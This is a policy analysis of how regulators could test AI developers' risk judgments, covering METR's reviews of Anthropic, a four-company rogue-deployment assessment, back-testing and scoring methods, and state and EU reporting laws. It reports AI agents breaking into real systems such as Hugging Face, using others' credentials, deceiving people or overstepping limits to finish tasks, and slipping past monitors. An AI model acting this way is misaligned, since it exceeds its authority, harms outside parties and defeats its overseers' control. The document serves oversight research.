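An outside assessor can check whether a developer's evidence supports its verdict, whereas comparing developers' estimates shows only which developer is more lenient than the others. METR, a nonprofit, checked Anthropic's risk judgments five times between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it repeatedly found the argument weaker than Anthropic had claimed. In the latest review, it also thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold that the company believed they had not yet reached.

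### METR's five reviews of Anthropic

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first report of this kind, concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed 16 of the report's claims. METR agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, which were that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

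METR's main objection was that the model might pursue a bad goal "instinctually", without writing out its reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests would not make this obvious. METR considered this unlikely, so the objection only slightly reduced its confidence in the verdict. Anthropic had also cited the model's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans, but METR thought this proved almost nothing. Anthropic had found that the model often made clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes. METR thought the model might manage hour-long programming tasks with enough expensive supporting software, but that sabotage would take far more ability.

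In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". This time it mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour were. The model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested that there was more to find. It was more confident in the verdict because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

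In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR again agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests had since shown that the model could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating such a field. METR objected to the wording of Anthropic's staff survey, its coarse answer options and its small sample. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one, and with only 16 people surveyed, each answer was 6% of the total. Anthropic's argument also did not consider that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

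The October 2026 review examined Anthropic's judgment that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of 15 July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight, but it was the most critical of the five reviews. According to Akinai (2026), in the Japanese news article *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Level Access*, the reviewers agreed that the risk was low but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They did not think the report's methods would reliably detect a high risk. They also thought that Anthropic had used a poor test of whether a model could get past the company's internal monitoring, and that some real incidents fitted a kind of misalignment the report had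 argued was unlikely.

A conclusion that a model is safe is likely to become outdated sooner if it depends on the model's limited ability than if it depends on good safeguards. If a model is safe because it cannot plan a complicated sabotage, a more capable successor may not be safe, even if the company changes nothing else. A regulator should therefore record both how safe each developer considers its model and why.

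The November review is the only one in which METR questioned Anthropic's position on a threshold. In August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

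Under Anthropic's July policy, AI research has dramatically accelerated if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR's estimate is close to that threshold. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks the threshold has already been met. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

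That range is wide enough that honest assessors could put Anthropic on either side of the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. METR also had evidence from after July. Its disagreement therefore does not prove that Anthropic was optimistic in August, but a regulator could count it as one case when testing whether developers' estimates cluster just below thresholds.

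METR did not have the same access each time.

| Review | What METR saw beyond the public report |
|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | The full report, an internal review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample test data, and answers from staff in writing and in interviews |
| METR, March 2026 | Five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
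| METR, May 2026 | An internal review, the survey questions, and results from Anthropic's monitoring of how fast its research was going |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | The internal version of the report |
| METR, November 2026 | The private version of the report and extensive other data |

Among the reviewers in this table, those with the least material wrote the harshest review. One reason is that the internal report included examples, omitted from the public version, of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. Akinai reports that these examples made the reviewers think the monitoring was weaker, and some risks of sabotaged safety research higher, than the public version suggested. A regulator who compared only public reports would have missed this evidence.

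### What agreement on "low" proves

Whether a verdict was optimistic depends on the evidence available at the time. METR agreed with Anthropic in March and May partly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, such as weeks of uneventful public use and METR's own later tests. Anthropic had little or none of this evidence when it first wrote "very low". METR came closest to finding optimism in its May review, where it thought the evidence in the report probably did not justify the verdict. However, Anthropic may have had good evidence that it left out of the report.

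The errors METR described in detail mostly made the models look safer than the evidence showed. In 2025, for example, Anthropic gave too much weight to the model's weakness against jailbreaks and was too sure that the model could not hide its reasoning. If such errors were random, some should have made the models look more dangerous, but the imbalance may partly reflect METR's task. METR was checking an argument that the risk was low, and a reviewer doing that will notice unjustified reassurance more readily than unjustified caution. A fairer test would have the same reviewers also check a report that concludes the risk is high, such as OpenAI's case for its Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra, and count the errors in each direction.

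METR also gave no figure for the risk of catastrophe to compare with Anthropic's, so nobody can calculate how optimistic Anthropic was. METR's verbal ratings were inconsistent too. In its 2025 review, it called the risk of sabotage "low" in the summary and "very low" in a later passage. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a change from "very low" to "low" as an increase in risk.

An outside assessor can also agree with a conclusion that the developer later changes. In July 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed Anthropic's February conclusions about chemical and biological weapons. Akinai reports that SecureBio received the unedited report, 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions over two months. SecureBio agreed that the risk from known weapons was very low but not negligible, and that the risk from new ones was low but considerably uncertain. A month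 later, Anthropic raised its February rating for known weapons to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, attributes the change to the contractor chats that had run without filters, a gap the company had not noticed earlier. If Anthropic's staff did not know about the gap when they answered SecureBio's questions, their answers could not have revealed it. Assessors therefore need to check for themselves that safeguards are running.

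Preparing for an outside review can lead a developer to find incidents it had missed. After its models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a fourth incident was in a set of transcripts the company had missed and discovered only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

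Reviews also change the reports. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. Such revisions help readers, but the published report then shows how optimistic the company was after an outsider's corrections. To measure how optimistic it was before them, a regulator would need the first draft the reviewer received.

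### A government test of the same model

Anthropic's August report covered Claude Mythos 5, which UK AISI also tested. On 4 August, ten days before Anthropic published its judgment that the risk was "low", UK AISI reported that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. This finding does not directly contradict Anthropic's judgment, because UK AISI was describing what the model did, not estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

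The UK AISI case counts against the reassuring explanation that a faulty test setup caused the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists criticisms of the company by Nathan Calvin, including that it wrote to Congress about Claude's break-ins and called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. In the three incidents it disclosed in July, the models had reached the internet because someone had set up the test wrongly. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that UK AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so a faulty setup cannot explain why the model had access there. The same post blames poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions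 in pursuit of a narrow task.

The government test was useful because UK AISI had set it up differently from Anthropic's. If the institute had rerun Anthropic's test with the same mistake, both explanations would still have been possible.

### One assessor, four companies

METR's five reviews cannot show whether Anthropic is more optimistic than its competitors, because they cover no other company. Anthropic publishes long reports (the one in August ran to 186 pages) and lets outsiders review them, so critics have a lot to examine. A regulator who ranked companies by the number of criticisms would therefore penalize the most open one. METR's 2025 review ended with 12 open issues, while a developer that published no report would have had none.

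METR has also assessed other developers, including OpenAI, whose GPT-5 it evaluated before release in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions meant to confirm that the test results were not misleading. The answers made METR more confident in its measurements. METR also had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning. This helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also revealed many cases of the model cheating.

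From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that the companies used internally, including models they had not released. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw text of their reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. According to an online summary of the report, all four companies also answered a detailed questionnaire. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all of them.

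METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found under each:

- **Means.** Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and stealth.
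- **Motive.** Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to seem to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had done something egregious to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

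Like a bank supervisors' exercise, this one had several companies answer to one assessor over the same period. But METR assessed the risk itself. It did not ask the four companies to judge the same system, nor did it grade their judgments against one another, and it tried not to invite comparisons of their capabilities or safety. Its public conclusion covers all four companies' agents together, so readers cannot tell which company had the best monitoring or the most optimistic view of its own agents.

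A regulator could get more from a similar exercise by asking each company for its own estimate first. Suppose company A puts the yearly chance of a serious rogue deployment at 1 in 10,000 and company B puts it at 1 in 2,000, while the assessor's figure for both is 1 in 1,000. A's estimate is a tenth of the assessor's and B's is half, so A is five times as lenient as B by this measure. If the assessor underestimated both companies' risks by the same factor, that error would cancel out of the ratio, as a shared error does when developers are compared with each other.

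### How independent the assessors are

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, and points first to personal relationships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

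METR's financial ties to AI companies are less direct. It refuses cash from them for its work but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had also supported the organisation from which METR split off. The foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and was one of four people who wrote the sabotage report that METR reviewed in 2025.

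METR acknowledges that its relationships with companies affect its work. In the four-company pilot, it let participants leave quietly, objected to relatively few of their redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. METR still stands by those conclusions.

METR's reviews of Anthropic could have come from either a friendly reviewer or an impartial one. A friendly reviewer might criticise the reasoning without challenging the verdict, because the verdict is what affects the company's plans. An impartial reviewer would do the same if the verdict was right but poorly argued. Some evidence suggests that METR is impartial. Jurkovic and colleagues published their criticism when Anthropic could have vetoed it, and they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. The November disagreement about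 the threshold also concerned something that matters to Anthropic. But METR has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model the company considers safe is dangerous, which would be a much harder test of its independence.

To find out sooner whether friendships explain METR's agreement with the company's verdict, a regulator could give one of the same reports to a second team that has no ties to the company and hasn't seen METR's review. If that team also agreed, friendships would be a less likely explanation. But the team would need to know the field well, and most people who do have worked at an AI company or with someone who has.

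METR has had much better access to Anthropic since mid-October 2026. Akinai reports that six METR staff can now use Anthropic's internal tools and systems about as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic can no longer block what they publish, though it can still remove certain kinds of information. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that bank supervisors place inside the largest banks. Gyges objects that those examiners work for the government and banks cannot remove them, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Another problem is that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

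Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. It thinks funding for evaluations should eventually come from governments or a fund with many contributors. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate its models and test its safeguards. It is also discussing an arrangement in which METR and other nonprofits would pay for part of the work themselves.

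## Can past risk judgments be scored against what happened?

An independent assessor's judgment can be as wrong as the company's own. Later events, where there are any, are a better check. Banks make this check every trading day through back-testing, comparing past risk estimates with what happened next.

### How banks test their loss estimates

If a bank's model is accurate, its losses should exceed its one-day 99% value-at-risk (VaR) on about 2.5 days in 250 trading days, roughly a year. Each such day is called an exception. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts banks' results into three zones. It now calls the middle zone amber, but some national rules, such as the Central Bank of Bahrain's *CA-9.6 Backtesting*, still call it yellow.

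| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if exceptions are twice as likely as they should be | Multiplier on the capital requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 1.50 |
| Amber (yellow) | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 1.70–1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 2.00 |

The chances come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which assumes that one day's result does not affect the next. They show why the Committee rejected a single cut-off. If supervisors failed every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and still pass 43.9% of those that produce exceptions at twice the proper rate. With a cut-off of ten, they would almost never reject an accurate model, but would pass 97% of the faulty ones. A result in the amber zone therefore leads to a higher capital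 requirement and a request for more information. In the red zone, the bank may lose permission to use its model.

The Committee tests one-day estimates because banks change their positions over longer periods, so a later outcome would be poor evidence about the positions they had assessed. Banks compare each estimate with both the actual profit or loss and what they would have made or lost if they had left the previous day's positions untouched. Supervisors use whichever comparison gives more exceptions, so a bank that escapes a large loss by trading during the day still gets an exception.

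### How to score a probability

The VaR test works because every estimate has the same 1% chance of failing. AI developers would give different probabilities for different events, which calls for a scoring rule. The most common is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose three forecasters each assess ten events, four of which happen.

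| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% for all ten | 0.33 |
| B | 40% for all ten | 0.24 |
| C | 70% for the four that happened, 20% for the other six | 0.06 |

A would have done better by answering 50% every time, which always scores 0.25. B is perfectly calibrated, since events it gave a 40% chance happened 40% of the time, but it could not tell which ones would happen. C could tell which events would happen and has by far the best score, although its probabilities were not perfectly calibrated. A regulator looking for optimism should pay most attention to calibration, because it shows whether a forecaster's probabilities are too low overall.

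The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance can expect a score of 0.090 by reporting 10% and 0.098 by reporting 1%.

### Why estimates of catastrophe resist scoring

Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% in each of 20 judgments, while the true chance is 1%. The probability that no catastrophe occurs is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If none occurs, the developer will get a better Brier score than a rival who gave the correct 1% each time.

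If the true chance of a catastrophe were 1% for each judgment, a regulator would need 299 judgments for a 95% chance of seeing even one catastrophe. Five developers that each made one judgment every three months would take about 15 years to produce that many. At least one catastrophe in the first 20 judgments is about nine times as likely if the true chance is 1% as it is if the true chance is 0.1%. A catastrophe that early would therefore be strong evidence for the higher figure, but the judgments are meant to prevent it.

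A different scoring rule helps only a little. Under the Brier score, a developer that reports a 0.1% risk of catastrophe when the true risk is 1% can expect a score less than 1% worse than if it had reported 1%. The logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. It raises the expected penalty to about 25%, but the developer is penalized only if a catastrophe happens.

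### Claims that can be scored

Forecasts of more common events are much easier to test. Forecaster A gave each of ten events a 10% chance, and four of them happened. If A's estimates had been right and the events independent, four or more would have happened only about 1.3% of the time. This result is good evidence that A's estimates were too low.

The evidence weakens if the events have a common cause. Suppose AI progresses unusually fast in one year out of five, and each event has a 30% chance in those years and a 5% chance in other years. The average chance is still 10%, but the chance of four or more events rises to about 7%. A regulator should therefore ask about different kinds of event and spread the questions over several years.

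Scoring past judgments would also require a fair number of forecasts. If each developer made 50 independent forecasts of 10%, flagging those with ten or more events would wrongly flag an accurate developer about 2.5% of the time. It would also miss 44% of developers whose events happened twice as often as they had forecast.

Four kinds of claim would suit this treatment. The forecasts in the table are invented.

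| Claim | Example forecast | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| When a model will cross a threshold | 40% by 30 June | An outside assessor's ruling, using the threshold's wording on the day of the forecast |
| Whether someone will break a safeguard | 15% that a prompt gets past the biology filters on most questions within 90 days | Reports from users and paid testers |
| How often monitoring misses an incident | 5% of staged sabotage attempts | Staged attempts, and later searches of old records |
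| Whether later testing will find stronger capabilities | 20% that the model passes a hacking test within six months that it failed before release | A retest with better tools and more attempts |

OpenAI has scored some of its own forecasts. Its method, Deployment Simulation, replays past conversations with a new model to estimate how often the model will misbehave after release. OpenAI registered predictions in advance for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking, such as lying about tool use. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10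 times in 100,000, such an estimate would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors reached a factor of about ten.

These results are useful, but the 1.5 figure treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts were optimistic. A regulator would also want to know the direction of each error. If errors were equally likely in either direction, at least 15 of 20 forecasts would turn out too low only about 2% of the time, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation for such a result. Forecasts that are accurate for common misbehaviour may also be inaccurate for rare disasters.

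The score also depends on how well the outcome is measured. The Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious signs of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could check this forecast against real use, since it now monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers. But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. If monitoring catches a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, the forecast will look more accurate than it was.

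Old incidents can provide a rough test of monitoring. Anthropic checked whether its current safeguards would have stopped three break-ins by its models. A filter that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two. With so few cases, the filter's true miss rate could be from about 1% to 91%. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the worst case because that reasoning led it to treat the attack as a simulation.

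### A small record from 2026

The break-ins of summer 2026 make it possible to check some real risk judgments. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It reports that its agents reached the public internet on 8 July through a flaw in a server that supplied them with software. They looked for material that would help them solve the test, and between 11 and 13 July broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An unreleased research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

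Anthropic found its own cases soon afterwards. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three on 30 July, and a fourth followed in September. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, then used credentials from a computer that had installed it to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

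The earlier judgments come mainly from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). A judgment excluded an event if, assuming the judgment was right, the event should not have happened.

| Earlier judgment | What happened or came to light | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: in tests, GPT-5.6 models were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" | The break-in at Hugging Face | Allowed it for Sol, did not address the research model |
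| OpenAI, July: GPT-5.6 oversteps users' intentions more than GPT-5.5, but "absolute rates remain low" | The same break-in | Allowed it |
| Anthropic, February: the risk of catastrophe from sabotage is "very low but not negligible" | Four break-ins, no catastrophe | Allowed them |
| Anthropic, February: a model that made many apparent sabotage attempts would be "likely to be detected" | An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems in January, and Anthropic found out in August | Did not address it |
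| Anthropic, July: its first three incidents were "closer to operational failures" | Six weeks later, Anthropic's fuller analysis found misalignment | Excluded it |
| Anthropic, April: the risk from Claude Mythos Preview is "very low, but higher than for previous models" | In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" | Held up |

OpenAI's judgment about hacking is the hardest to classify. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" but not "Critical", and its definition of High already includes automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, but it did so by repeating an attack that other agents had used, and the server blocked its attempts to go further. OpenAI had also warned in June that benchmarks "cannot capture every way a model may be used or combined with other tools". After the break-in, OpenAI again rated the August versions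 of Sol and the smaller model Luna as High. A critic could reply that a production server at a large software platform is a hardened target and that the agents attacked it without human help, and OpenAI's definition does not settle the matter.

Only one judgment in the table was inconsistent with what later came to light, and it was an explanation of past events, not a forecast. Anthropic had based it on Claude's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

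Later events did not contradict the companies' main verdicts, because those verdicts ruled out very little. Almost any event short of a catastrophe is compatible with a very low risk of catastrophe, so the break-ins neither refute nor support Anthropic's February verdict.

Two of the warnings were more informative. In April, Anthropic wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and four months later its rating went up, though Anthropic sets that rating itself. The other warning came in a February report, quoted by NDTV, in which Anthropic described "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" by Claude Opus 4.6 and emails the model had sent without permission. Models from both companies later used other people's credentials in the break-ins.

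Neither company seems to have forecast how quickly it would notice an escape, which would have been the most useful forecast here. OpenAI detected suspicious activity 11 days after its agents reached the internet, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case. If each company had given itself a 95% chance of noticing within a week, both would have missed that deadline, which should happen only once in 400 times if the probabilities were accurate and the outcomes independent.

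### Did people outside the companies do better?

An underestimate suggests self-interest only if people with nothing to gain would have avoided it. Outsiders have also had reason to underestimate AI progress. The research group Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability had clearly accelerated since 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. Anyone who extended the earlier trend would have missed this. For example, if a measure tripled every year and then began to grow tenfold every year, a forecast based on the old trend would be too low by a factor of about 11 after two years. Epoch AI cautions that its measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

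Other outside forecasts are too imprecise to score. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* suggests that, if recent trends hold, AI agents may match human researchers on difficult months-long projects "in under a decade". That forecast would be correct whether agents took two years or nine to reach that level.

Outsiders foresaw the kind of attack that happened in July. Cyber Daily quotes Hugging Face as saying that the break-in matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", in which an AI agent carries out the attack. METR's four-company assessment came closer, concluding that agents could start a small rogue deployment but not defend it. OpenAI's agents created 22 administrator accounts on the software server, and staff removed them within a day of the alert that started the investigation. But METR had seen confidential information from the companies, which may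 explain its success as much as its independence does.

On the other hand, METR and SecureBio both agreed with Anthropic's February verdicts, including the one on known biological and chemical weapons that Anthropic later raised. This mixed evidence gives no strong reason to think that only developers underestimate AI, and it doesn't show whether they do so more than others.

A regulator could check whether A was optimistic by asking outside forecasters the same questions on the same day. Suppose they had given each of A's ten events a 25% chance, where A gave 10%. It would then have been unremarkable for four or more of the events to occur, with a probability of about 22%, compared with 1.3% under A's estimates. If the outsiders had also said 10%, the events may simply have been hard to foresee. The outsiders should see the same evidence as the developer, or the regulator would be comparing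 knowledge as well as judgment.

### What can distort a score

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a hacking test, but they decided not to stop it. On 5 July, they found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the software server. Four days later, OpenAI published its judgment of GPT-5.6.

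These events can easily look like a clear warning once we know how July ended. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not grasped the significance of the messages. A fair reviewer would also need to know how many similar alerts had led to nothing. The regulator could give reviewers the company's records as they stood on 9 July, mixed with records from uneventful weeks, and tell them what happened only after they had rated the danger.

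A record that starts from incidents has a related flaw, because it leaves out most of the judgments after which nothing went wrong. The Basel test avoids this by counting all 250 days. When developers make forecasts, an AI regulator should likewise choose which ones to score before anyone knows the outcomes.

Vague wording also makes scoring impossible, a point Cotra makes about companies' claims on loss of control. OpenAI's phrase "absolute rates remain low" would fit either one serious violation in a thousand tasks or one in a million.

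A good warning can look like a false alarm if the developer acts on it. Suppose a developer gives its model a 30% chance of breaking out of its test environment, improves the isolation, and sees no escape. The forecast may have been right when the developer made it. Banks handle a similar problem by calculating what they would have lost if they had left their positions unchanged. A developer could keep a copy of the old test environment, cut off from real systems, and test whether the model would have escaped from it. Anthropic has done something similar by recreating the Mythos 5 case. In one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A simulation may still not predict what the models would do on the real internet.

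Changes of threshold or method can make an old forecast impossible to check. In a February 2026 statement quoted by SOFX, Anthropic said it had known when it released Claude Opus 4.5 that future models would be close to its threshold for automated AI research. METR now thinks the company may have crossed its early-warning threshold, which makes the forecast look good, but Anthropic had rewritten its policy in the meantime, so the two thresholds are not the same. OpenAI had a similar problem with its simulations. It forecast how often GPT-5.5 would misbehave, but then changed its method so much that it called a fair check of those forecasts "infeasible". The new method may well be better, but OpenAI could have scored the forecasts if it had also run the old one for one more release.

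The worst scoring system would reward silence, because a developer that forecasts nothing is never wrong. The Basel rules count a day as an exception if a bank cannot produce its VaR or its profit and loss for that day. An AI regulator could similarly set standard questions and score a missing answer as a forecast of 50%. If an event had a true chance of 10%, a developer that kept silent would get a Brier score of 0.25, worse than the 0.09 that an honest forecast of 10% would average.

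Developers can also avoid bad scores by not looking for incidents. Anthropic's first search missed its fourth break-in, and a company that had not searched at all would have had no incidents to report. The regulator should therefore require a minimum search and publish the size of the search next to the number of incidents found.

### What developers must record at the time

Most of these problems are much easier to prevent than to fix. The table shows an invented entry that a developer could have filed on 9 July 2026, before any break-in was public.

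| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The event | An agent in an internal hacking test reaches the public internet without permission |
| The system | The exact model version, without the safeguards that protect released products |
| Probability and deadline | 5% by 31 December |
| Safeguards assumed | The test environment blocks internet access, and staff review every alert within a day |
| Evidence available | Test results and all recent alerts, including those that staff considered harmless |
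| Who decides, and how | An outside assessor, from the original logs |
| How the company will look | A monthly search of all transcripts from hacking tests |
| What would change the estimate | Any successful attack on a server that the test environment relies on |

An entry like this would have exposed two problems immediately. Agents had already attacked such a server in June, so OpenAI would have had to explain why 5% was still reasonable. Agents had also reached the internet the day before OpenAI made the forecast, so it was already wrong, and the monthly search should have revealed this.

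The developer should file the whole entry with someone outside the company on the day it makes the judgment, and should never overwrite it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says Anthropic changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons quietly and retroactively. Anthropic was right to correct the rating, but anyone scoring the company needs both ratings, their dates and the reason for the change. Banks must similarly document and explain every exception.

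Developers also have to keep the raw records long enough for someone to find what they missed. In August, Anthropic could identify the January break-in only because it still had the transcripts.

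## Who could run a comparison, and how would secrets be protected?

Comparing developers' risk judgments requires one body to see several companies' answers, and the companies will want to know who else can see them. Regulators in America and Europe have begun to collect such judgments, though not to compare them.

### What regulators can already obtain

| Law | Who receives the material | What developers provide | Comparing and publishing |
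|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of the risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months | No rule on comparing; the summaries are exempt from public-records requests |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Similar summaries | The office can add reporting or publication requirements |
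| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | An independent auditor | Evidence for a yearly audit | Each audit covers one company |
| The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | A report on each of their most capable models | No rule on comparing; the AI Office must protect trade secrets |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies these duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their summaries can cover models the public has never seen, so the Office of Emergency Services may hold judgments from several rivals that outsiders could not otherwise compare. But the law does not prescribe a format, so one company could send a paragraph and another 30 pages. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and it has no explicit power to demand the evidence behind a summary.

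The office must also produce an anonymised annual report from January 2027, but this covers only safety incidents. One clause lets the state pass incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government and other agencies, but it doesn't cover the risk summaries. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement.

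New York's law is very similar. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) also requires large developers to send the new office summaries of their internal-use assessments. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that both states define catastrophic risk the same way, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Summaries from different companies should therefore at least concern the same harm, although a common template would have to standardize much else.

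New York's office can also ask for more than California's. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) allows it to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could probably use this power to make every company fill in the same template. It is less clear whether it could make a company assess another company's model, since that goes beyond reporting what the company already knows.

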